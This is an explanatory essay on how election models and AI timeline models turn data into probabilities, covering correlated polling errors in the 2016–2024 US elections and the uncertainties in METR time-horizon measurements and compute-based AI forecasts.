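# Correlated errors and structural uncertainty in AI timeline models

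## How election models and AI timeline models produce probabilities

An AI timeline model explicitly calculates a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. The milestone of most interest is transformative AI, whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many models instead forecast a narrower event, such as the point at which a leading AI company no longer needs human programmers. Researchers build these models from data on computing power, test results and the pace of research, and publish probabilities for different dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one.

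Election forecasters also use models to turn data, mainly polls, into probabilities. They have done this for longer than AI forecasters, and they can check their forecasts against the result of each election. Two of their lessons apply to AI, one about correlated errors and the other about structural uncertainty. Correlated errors are errors in several measurements, inputs or models that tend to go in the same direction, or in opposite directions, so they do not average out as independent errors would. Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations, that is, about which factors matter and how they connect. Either can make a forecast more confident than it should be.

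### From polls to a chance of winning

Suppose a candidate leads by 3 percentage points in an average of recent polls. Forecasters usually give newer and larger polls more weight in that average, and some adjust for polling firms whose results lean towards one party. To turn the lead into a probability, the forecaster estimates how wrong such averages tend to be by comparing past poll averages with election results. If past errors fit a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, a computer can draw a random error from that curve, add it to the 3-point lead, record the winner, and repeat. The candidate wins about 7,700 of 10,000 simulated elections, so the forecaster publishes a 77% chance of winning.

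A US presidential election is more complicated to simulate because a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, which are awarded state by state. Each simulation draws a result for every state, assigns the electoral votes and adds them up. When election day is far off, forecasters also widen the probability distribution because voters may change their minds.

In this example, the forecaster took the 3-point lead from the polls but supplied the 4-point standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the same polls would give the candidate a 69% chance of winning.

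### Distance divided by speed

Timeline models also run many simulations and count the results. What they simulate is an arrival date, and underneath the detail they get it from one division:

years to go = distance ÷ speed

The distance is the gap between today's AI and the milestone, and the speed is how much of that gap developers close each year. Both are often measured in effective compute, which is the amount of training computation that older methods would have needed to reach the same capability. If a new method reaches last year's results with half the computation, effective compute doubles even if the number of chips stays the same.

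Suppose the milestone needs about 300,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, or 5.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose also that every year developers quadruple their computation and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude, so reaching the milestone takes about 5 years (5.5 divided by 1.1).

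Nobody knows the distance or the speed exactly, so the modeller gives each a probability distribution. The computer repeatedly draws a distance and a speed, divides the distance by the speed, and records the arrival year. The model's probability of arrival before 2035 is the share of runs with an arrival year before 2035. Because the speed is the divisor, symmetric uncertainty about it produces a skewed distribution of dates, with a longer tail on the late side. In the example, a speed 0.4 higher than expected shortens the wait from 5 years to 3.7, but a speed 0.4 lower lengthens it to 7.9.

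### Models based on computing power

The oldest timeline models based their forecasts on the computing power of the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 how many operations per second the brain performs and expected machines to match it in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" turned this idea into a full probability model. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train, rather than run, a transformative system, using several biological reference points, or anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor is the computation evolution performed over the history of animal life to produce the brain. Other anchors are based on how much training a model would need if it had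 as many adjustable values as the brain or the genome. According to a review of the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the estimates ran from 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a single probability distribution for the computation required.

The other half of the report dealt with supply. Cotra projected how quickly algorithms would become more efficient, how quickly hardware would become cheaper, and how much more developers would be willing to spend on one training run. Together these give the effective compute a developer could afford in each future year. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is then the share of the requirement distribution that lies below what a developer could afford that year. Epoch AI's summary gives probabilities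 of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

Those figures are now out of date. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 two years later. The forecast from a successor, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also changed. That model added the effect of AI on AI research, and with Davidson's original settings it gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with the newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

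Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", published in 2023, estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from a scaling law instead of from biology. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a language model's errors shrink as its training computation grows. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the steps. Epoch AI assumed that an AI can write papers as well as a scientist if a judge would have to read more than a paper's worth of its text to tell the two apart. It used the scaling law to convert that standard into an amount of computation, allowing for human judges being slower than ideal ones. It then lowered the probability of amounts that developers had already tried without producing transformative AI, and compared the remaining estimates with the same three projections that Cotra used, for algorithms, hardware and spending. The result was a 10% chance of transformative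 AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. The 2025 date has passed, but that does not refute a 10% forecast.

### Models that extend a trend

A trend model plots a measure of what AI can do against time and continues the line, without estimating how much computation a capability needs. The measure forecasters use most is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which it succeeds half the time (or at another stated rate).

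METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has them attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and falls back on estimates. An AI system then tries each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve to the results of the form

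p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. It succeeds on average at about half of the tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project.

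METR found that the horizons of leading models have grown exponentially, so they fall near a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates that horizons doubled a little under twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The distance-over-speed formula applies, with distance measured in doublings. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and the milestone is tasks that would fill a working year of 2,000 hours, the gap is 7.4 doublings. Closing it would take 3.7 years at one doubling every six months, or 2.5 years at one every four months.

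Long time horizons are hard to measure, however. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published a revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An extrapolation of the time horizon is therefore mainly a forecast about tasks with checkable answers.

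A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on a wider range of tests. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single capability score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have gained about 6 points a year. Unlike an hour of work, an ECI point has no everyday meaning, so a forecaster who extends this trend still has to decide which score corresponds to the milestone.

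### A model with feedback

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them, and may speed up the trend that forecasters are extending. Simple extrapolation does not model this feedback loop. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised during 2026, simulates AI progress with the loop included. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the simulation into three stages.

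The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the modellers start from METR's trend and guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. METR measured the horizon's growth over calendar time, but the modellers relate it to effective compute, because the growth of effective compute can change. That growth may slow if chip production, investment or energy supplies reach their limits, or speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The modellers also allow each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the one before. They argue that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

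Coding carries out experiments, but someone still has to choose them, so the second stage tracks research taste, the skill of picking directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. The third stage follows AI that improves itself without human help. The outcome depends on whether good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. In some runs superintelligence arrives within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

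In the formula, the speed now depends on how much of the distance has been covered. If the speed rises steadily with the distance covered, from 1.1 orders of magnitude a year at the start to 2.2 at the end, the gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude takes about 3.5 years to close instead of 5. The real model has many more components, and its designers acknowledge that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Each designer enters his own guesses and gets his own distribution. By November 2026 the group had moved to early dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

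### Three kinds of uncertainty

Sampling error comes from measuring a limited number of cases, and it shrinks as cases are added. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can miss a candidate's true support by about 3 points either way by chance, and a poll of 4,000 by about 1.5 points. Estimates of an AI model's time horizon have the same kind of error when they rest on a handful of long tasks. Cotra reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Testing the model on more long tasks would narrow that interval.

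*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, shifted every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This kind of error therefore affects a forecaster's estimate of how far AI is from a given horizon more than the estimate of how fast it is approaching. Even so, a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

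Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model when the forecaster takes its equations as given. In the election example, the standard deviation is a parameter, and raising it from 4 points to 6 lowered the candidate's chance from 77% to 69%. In timeline models, the doubling time and the threshold for the milestone are parameters. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which alone removes 1.6 doublings, or roughly half a year. His median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

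Structural uncertainty remains even when every number in a model is right. An election model has to assume how a polling miss in one state relates to misses in others, and differences in that assumption explain much of why some forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election were more confident than others. METR's curve also rests on a structural assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted the shape of the curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, and it predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. By this estimate, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although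 both are tenfold. A doubling of the time horizon is then not a fixed unit of progress, and a more precise estimate of the doubling time would not correct for this.

Simulation accounts for the first two kinds of uncertainty but mostly leaves out the third. A computer can draw a million combinations of parameters, but it runs them all through the same equations. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier timeline model in December 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved about three to five years later. The change in equations contributed more to this shift than new evidence about AI did.

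### Where elections are easier

An election model predicts who will win on a known date, while an AI timeline model has to predict the date itself. Elections also have official results, whereas AI milestones depend heavily on their wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Forecasters can work out a typical polling error from past elections, but transformative AI has never arrived, so there is no record of how far forecasts of it usually miss, and there are few outcomes of any kind to score them on.

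## Polling errors that every state shares

Polls of the same race tend to miss in the same direction, and a miss in one state often comes with similar misses in others. A forecaster who treats each poll as independent evidence will therefore be too confident, however many polls there are.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose several firms poll the same race. Part of each firm's error is its own, because by chance it reached a few too many of one candidate's supporters. Another part is common to all the firms, perhaps because the same kind of voter refuses to talk to any of them. The error of poll number i is then

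error of poll i = b + e_i

where b is the same for every poll and e_i is independent from one poll to the next. The errors are correlated because each of them contains b. If one poll turns out to be 3 points too kind to a candidate, the others probably are too.

When a forecaster averages n polls, the e_i mostly cancel and b stays. In terms of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation,

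variance of the average = shared variance + (sampling variance ÷ n)

Only the second term shrinks as polls are added.

Suppose 20 polls put a candidate at 52% on average in a two-candidate race. Each poll has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 3 points, about what a poll of 280 people would have, and all 20 share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster who ignores the shared error calculates the variance of the average as 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45, for a standard deviation of 0.67 points. That puts the candidate about three standard deviations above 50%, with a 99.9% chance of winning. Adding the shared variance of 4 gives a total of 4.45 and a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which lowers the chance of winning to about 83% and makes the risk of losing more than 100 times higher.

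Adding more polls to the 20 would barely change the forecast. It gives the candidate a 71% chance of winning with one poll, 83% with 20, and 84% with an unlimited number. Because the 20 polls share some of their error, they narrow the forecast about as much as three polls would if each had the same total error but their errors were independent.

Polling errors can also be shared between states. Suppose the candidate is at 52% in three states and loses the election only by losing all three. The chance of losing any one of them is 17%. If each state's polls have their own shared error, unrelated to the errors in the other two, the chance of losing all three is 0.17 cubed, or about 0.5%. If a single shared error affects the polls in all three states, the chance is about 11%. Irizarry (2016), in *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, made this point about Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan the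 day after that year's presidential election. He also explained that forecasters cannot detect the shared error from one election's polls, because all of those polls contain it. They have to judge its likely size from past elections.

### How large the shared error is

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the election results. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They measured errors in a candidate's share of the two-party vote. An error of 2 points in the share is an error of 4 points in the lead, so their figures look smaller than those of researchers who measure the lead.

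The polls' typical error (the root mean square) was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most published margins of error implied. Pollsters usually calculate those margins as if they had sampled voters at random, and set them so that the election result should fall inside 95% of the time. It fell inside for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

If the polls had merely been noisy, averaging them would have removed most of the error. To test whether noise could explain errors that large, the researchers simulated polls with no shared error and twice the variance of random sampling. The averages of the real polls strayed much further from the results than the averages of the simulated ones. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that gives each election its own bias, common to all its polls. The average size of that bias was 2.1 points in Senate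 races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When they fitted the same model to simulated random samples, where the true bias was zero, the estimate was 0.2.

Over the whole period the errors centred on zero, so on average the polls favoured neither party. The direction of the bias changed from one election to the next, so a forecaster could not have corrected for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

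Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several causes of shared polling errors. Polling firms miss the same hard-to-reach people, and they use similar questions to decide who is likely to vote, so a surprise in turnout skews all their polls together. They also correct for missing respondents in similar ways, and most did not adjust for the fact that supporters of the candidate who is behind are less likely to answer. Within a state, the bias in presidential polls and the bias in Senate polls had a correlation of 0.50. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues write that shared bias "persists unchanged, even when averaging over a large number of surveys." It does less harm to estimates of change, because a bias that stays constant during a campaign cancels when a forecaster compares this week's polls with last month's.

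Some apparent polling error is voters changing their minds after the poll, and the original model allowed opinion to change only in a straight line. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, allowed it to vary from day to day, ending at the actual result. They concluded that earlier estimates of bias had been about 10% too extreme for presidential elections and 25% too extreme for Senate elections. They still found that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020.

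The factor of two is not a general rule either. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics*, a 2026 blog post about the study, objected that bias does not depend on sample size. A huge online poll has a tiny stated margin of error but may still have a large bias, so doubling the margin would not cover it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the study's authors, agreed.

### The forecasts of 2016

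Before the 2016 presidential election, every major model favored Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump, but their estimates of his chances varied widely. A New York Times comparison, reproduced on the course page *Statistical Models and Uncertainty*, shows that Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning, the Times's own model 15%, Daily Kos 8%, the Huffington Post 2% and the Princeton Election Consortium less than 1%.

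The national polls did well in 2016, even though Trump won. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022) calls them "remarkably accurate" on Clinton's margin in the popular vote. The state polls did worse. In its post-mortem, FiveThirtyEight reported that Clinton fell short of its polling averages by 4 points in Michigan and Minnesota, by 5 in Pennsylvania and by 6 in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin. She did better than her polls in 11 states and the District of Columbia, but she was certain to win nearly all of them anyway. Had she done 2 points better everywhere, she would have won the presidency, and the polls would have picked the right winner in 49 of the 50 states.

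The forecasters used similar polls and found similar leads. Silver wrote that the most important reason he gave Trump a higher chance was that he assumed polling errors are correlated. FiveThirtyEight's simulations included an error shared by the whole country and others shared by a region or demographic group. When Clinton lost Wisconsin in a simulation, she usually had trouble in Michigan too.

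Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, gave the same explanation. On the eve of the election, he had put the correlated error at less than 1 point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about 4 points. The two sites had very similar estimates of Clinton's lead, and the difference in assumed error is large enough to account for most of the gap between their forecasts. A lead of 2.5 points gives a 99% chance of winning if the standard deviation is 1 point, and 73% if it is 4. Wang had started with a correlated error of 3 points and set it to shrink as the election approached, so Clinton's chance of winning rose even when her lead did not. He wrote that the value "seemed like a minor parameter" when he chose it in July.

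Other choices also made the models' forecasts differ. About 12% of voters in the final national polls had not settled on Clinton or Trump, compared with 3% who were uncommitted in 2012, and FiveThirtyEight widened the uncertainty in its forecast to allow for them. According to Irizarry, FiveThirtyEight's adjustments to the raw polls also moved them about 1.5 points towards Trump on average.

Some forecasters considered correlated error but judged it to be small. Drew Linzer, who built the Daily Kos model, discussed it in his final forecast on his site, Votamatic, where he put Trump's chance at about 12%. His evidence was that in 2012 Barack Obama beat his polls in eight of the 15 close states and Mitt Romney beat his in the other seven, as one would expect if the errors were unrelated. But all the states in one election share a single draw of the common error. That draw may have been small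 in the close states in 2012, and 15 states from one year are weak evidence of how large it can get.

Gelman made a related mistake with the data scientist Pierre-Antoine Kremp. Their forecast allowed for correlated errors between states, although Gelman later thought the correlations might have been too low. As the election neared, they updated it with early-vote tallies. Gelman knew that the polls could be wrong because some people do not answer, and the tallies because early voters differ from later ones. But both favored Clinton, and in *Election forecasting updating error* (2016) he wrote that this agreement had given them "a false feeling of near-certainty." They had included no correlation between the errors in the early-vote estimates, so each state's tally counted as independent evidence, and their forecast ended up putting Clinton's chance of winning close to 100%.

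If two independent indicators would each justify an 85% chance of victory in an otherwise even race, together they justify a 97% chance. If the second indicator is wrong whenever the first one is, the chance stays at 85%, even though the forecaster sees the same agreement between them.

### Wider forecasts in 2020

Forecasters built their next models with 2016 in mind. For the 2020 election, Gelman helped The Economist revise a model that Linzer had designed. The model's published description, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists corrections for one party's supporters being less willing to answer polls, and correlations between states based on their politics and demographics. The Economist's team also allowed for the possibility that all the polls overstated or understated Joe Biden's share of the vote together, by up to about 3 points. Forecasters still disagreed about how strongly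 to correlate the states.

Just before the election, the model gave Biden a 97% chance of winning. It predicted that he would receive about 54% of the two-party vote, with an interval of 51.5% to 57.3%. He won with about 52%. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, points out that the result was inside the interval, but concedes that an error of 2 points was at the high end of what the team had expected. The errors were larger in some key states. In Michigan and Wisconsin, the model predicted 54% for Biden, and he received 51%.

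Biden's victory therefore does little to support the 97%. The vote share is more informative, and it was close to the bottom of the range. For months, online betting markets had given Biden a 60% to 70% chance, while The Economist's model gave him 80% or 90%. Gelman attributes some of the gap to hopeful bettors, and some to risks that the model did not cover, such as legal fights over postal votes.

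Gelman considered how the model could have been less confident in *Post election post* (2020), written the day after the vote. One way was to assume larger errors. He admitted that, with so many factors involved, the team perhaps did not fully understand how uncertainty about who answers polls would combine with uncertainty about who votes. Another way was to shift the whole forecast towards the Republicans, assuming that the problems of 2016 would recur. The team had instead assumed that pollsters would fix them.

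Gelman later wished he had published the forecast as a function of the national polling error, showing Biden's chances if the polls were right, off by 1 point, and so on. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) had done something similar after the previous election. Its columnist took an imaginary state resembling Michigan, where Clinton led by 3.5 points in the polls, and imitated two forecasts, one cautious like FiveThirtyEight's and one confident like Princeton's. The table gives Clinton's chance of winning the state under each forecast, given how far the polls overstated her position.

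| Polls overstate Clinton by | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 99% |
| 1 point | 65% | 95% |
| 2 points | 59% | 84% |
| 3 points | 53% | 63% |
| 4 points | 47% | 37% |

The confident model's 99% depends almost entirely on the polls being right. A shared error of 3 points, which is ordinary by historical standards, lowers it by 36 percentage points, compared with only 17 for the cautious model's figure. Readers can't see this dependence from a single published probability.

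### Small errors and a sweep in 2024

By 2024, forecasters routinely allowed for a large shared error. *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* (2024), published by 538 (formerly FiveThirtyEight) a few days before the vote, described the site's method. Its modellers drew the polling error in competitive states from a distribution with a spread of 3.8 points on the margin between the candidates. They made the spread slightly wider than other forecasters did because polls had missed by more over the previous decade. Half the simulated errors favoured Trump and half favoured Kamala Harris.

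According to 538 (2024), neither candidate led the polls by more than 2.1 points in any of the seven swing states, so a small polling error could tip all seven the same way. For that reason, 538 gave about even odds on the winner but a 60% chance that one candidate would win more than 300 electoral votes, despite the close polls.

The final forecasts were nearly all toss-ups. MNI's *DDHQ Leans Slightly to Trump in Final Forecast* lists Harris's chance of winning as 50% in both 538's model and Silver's new model, and 56% in The Economist's. Harris won 50.015% of the 80,000 simulations Silver ran, The Independent reported. He usually runs 40,000, and doubling that number made the calculation more precise but did not improve the polls it used.

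Trump won all seven swing states. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* notes that this was the most likely outcome in Silver Bulletin's model, and that a Harris sweep was the next most likely. If the seven states had been independent coin tosses, a Trump sweep would have had a 1 in 128 chance.

AAPOR's task force on the 2024 polls found that they were unusually accurate and nearly all missed in the same direction. The table uses figures from AAPOR (2025) for state-level presidential polls in the last two weeks of each campaign, with errors in percentage points of the lead. The first error column ignores direction. In the second, misses in opposite directions cancel, so it shows how far the polls leaned as a group.

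| Election | Average size of error | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.7 | 1.7 towards Republicans |
| 2004 | 3.3 | 1.1 towards Democrats |
| 2008 | 3.5 | 0.2 towards Democrats |
| 2012 | 3.2 | 1.9 towards Republicans |
| 2016 | 5.7 | 3.3 towards Democrats |
| 2020 | 4.8 | 4.0 towards Democrats |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 2.6 towards Democrats |

The 2024 state polls were the most accurate in a presidential year since 1944, but averaging them helped forecasters very little because nearly all of the error was in the same direction. The polls overstated Harris's position in each of the seven swing states, by between 0.6 points in Georgia and 3.3 in Arizona. The errors in 2008 were about as large, but they almost cancelled out.

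The polls also agreed with each other more than before. Within a swing state, the standard deviation of the reported leads was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Silver Bulletin attributes some of this to herding, in which pollsters adjust or withhold results that look out of line. The AAPOR task force tested for herding by checking whether new polls were closer to those published in the week before than to those published in the week after, as they should be if firms were copying each other. It found no such difference overall. It also took raw responses from several polls and weighted them all to the same demographics and 2020 vote. The spread between them shrank to about what the firms had published, so similar methods are enough to explain the agreement.

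Pollsters who used similar methods also made the same mistake. AAPOR reports that most surveys relied on the assumption that the 2024 electorate would be distributed much like that of 2020. Turnout then rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had leaned towards Biden, which explains a moderate share of the remaining error. A forecaster who took the narrow spread between polls as a sign of accuracy would have been misled, because most of the polls shared this assumption.

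### The case that the polls were to blame

In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, Linzer argues that the polls failed in 2016 and that no reasonable model using them could have predicted Trump's victory. His polling averages had Clinton ahead by 5 points in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and by 7 in Michigan, but she lost all three. The best estimate from every poll-based model was a Clinton win with 323 electoral votes. Linzer says FiveThirtyEight's probability of a Clinton win was closer to 50% because it trusted the polls less, not because it read them as better for Trump.

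A commenter on Gelman's post, writing as Xi'an, went further and found it strange to blame correlation. Xi'an argued that if polls keep failing to predict results, there is "a chasm between the data collected and the final outcome," and researchers should reconsider polling itself. On this view, adding a correlated error to a model only describes the failure. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* (2024) gives this view some support, reporting that the industry failed to correct the problem in the four years after 2020.

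Modelling a shared error does not identify its cause, and a symmetric allowance for the error does not change the central estimate. The error most likely comes from the polling data, so forecasters cannot correct it by changing a correlation. Gelman suspects that people who answer polls differ from those who do not, even within the same age group, education level and party. Response rates for many political polls are below 10%, and in 2020 even the polls that adjusted for all of those traits were off by about 2 points.

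A forecast includes a probability as well as a best guess, so forecasters had to judge how strong the evidence of Clinton's lead was. Models with the same 323-vote map gave Trump chances ranging from under 1% to 29%, and anyone preparing for the outcome would have acted differently on those two numbers. Chance's *Epic Fail?* argues that the polls showed what journalists would usually call a dead heat and did not justify near-certainty that Clinton would win. Another commenter, Alex Godofsky, told Xi'an that the two explanations fit together, because even very inaccurate polls would average out well if their errors were independent. A large gap between the average and the result is therefore a sign that the errors were correlated. Linzer's own check also suggests this. When he removed the two firms that had supplied the most polls, 29% of the total, his forecast barely changed, because the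 remaining firms had made the same error.

Correcting the polls by the amount they missed in the previous election would have helped in 2020 and 2024 but hurt in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. According to AAPOR, polls for all offices leaned towards the Democrats by 3.1 points in 2016 but by only 0.1 in 2018, so a forecaster who subtracted the 2016 error would have turned an almost perfect average into a 3-point miss. In 2022 the polls leaned slightly towards the Republicans. The polls leaned towards the Democrats in the last three presidential elections, a streak that is rare in the history of polling, and Trump was on the ballot in all three. AAPOR could not say whether the pattern will continue when he is no longer running.

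Linzer wanted more polls from more firms with different methods and viewpoints. More polls of the same kind reduce only the variance formula's second term, which is already small. Different methods can reduce the first term, because firms that reach voters in different ways are less likely to miss the same ones. Pollsters have since become more alike. In the discussion of *Survey Statistics*, a researcher described a newer analysis of 6,375 polls from 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022, in which the errors had become smaller and more uniform.

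## Correlated errors in the inputs of a timeline model

The inputs of a single timeline model can have correlated errors. METR measures every AI system against the same tasks, so a mistake about those tasks affects all the time horizons. Forecasters also estimate the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms from overlapping data, so errors in the two estimates are often correlated. Some of these errors add up and make a forecast too confident, while others cancel out.

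### What METR's intervals cover

In January 2026, METR published a note on the limits of its time-horizon measurements. Its example was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

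METR calculates the interval by resampling. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then refits the success curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval measures sampling error, which is how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

Redrawing the sample never changes the human time recorded for a task. If METR listed all its long tasks at twice their true length, every redraw would contain the same mistake, and the interval would be no wider.

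That possibility matters because METR has few human times for long tasks. Fithian reports that people typically make about four attempts at a task, but for 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. According to the January note, most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, meaning no times from people who did the work. Those tasks largely determine the horizons of the newest AI systems. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

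Even the sampling error is partly shared. Every AI system attempts the same tasks, so if the long ones happen to be unusually easy for AI, all the recent systems get horizons that are too long. Testing more systems would not fix this. The shared error has less effect on comparisons between systems, and METR says the uncertainty about the difference between two systems is somewhat smaller. The 228 tasks also provide less information than 228 unrelated ones would, because they belong to 79 families and AI systems tend to get similar results within a family. METR allows for this by giving less weight to tasks from large families.

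### Choices that move every horizon

METR warns that different conventions for calculating how long tasks take humans could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. One convention is the type of average, since an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher than METR's geometric mean. Another is how to treat people who fail. METR leaves them out because they often failed for irrelevant reasons, but an attempt abandoned after six hours may also be evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%.

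Other considerations would shorten the horizons. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR recruits. METR also thinks its recorded times are probably longer than professionals would need for similar work on projects they already know.

These effects are small compared with the Opus 4.5 interval. At one doubling every four months, an increase of 25% equals about six weeks of progress and an increase of 47% about two months. But METR could narrow the interval by adding long tasks, whereas a convention would affect the new tasks the same way as the old ones. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, which is small next to the factor of 2.3 from a systematic error.

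### Errors that change the slope

A forecaster who extends the trend needs its slope as well as its latest point. Whether an error in the human times affects the slope depends on how the error varies with task length. A simple way to write this is

recorded time = a × (true time)^k

If k is 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor, a. On a logarithmic scale, this error moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. If k is greater than 1, METR overstates the times for long tasks by more than those for short ones, and horizons appear to grow faster than they do. The true doubling time is then k times the measured one.

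METR argues that errors of this second kind have little effect on the long-run trend because its longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks but gradually become too long, reaching twice the true time for the longest tasks, the true range is 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 6 months should be 6.5. For the same reason, METR says it hardly matters whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

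Over a short period, the same error matters much more. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 5 hours in a year, which implies a doubling time of 5.2 months. If the tasks rated at 1 hour really take 1 hour but those rated at 5 hours take only 2.5, the true doubling time is 9.1 months. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

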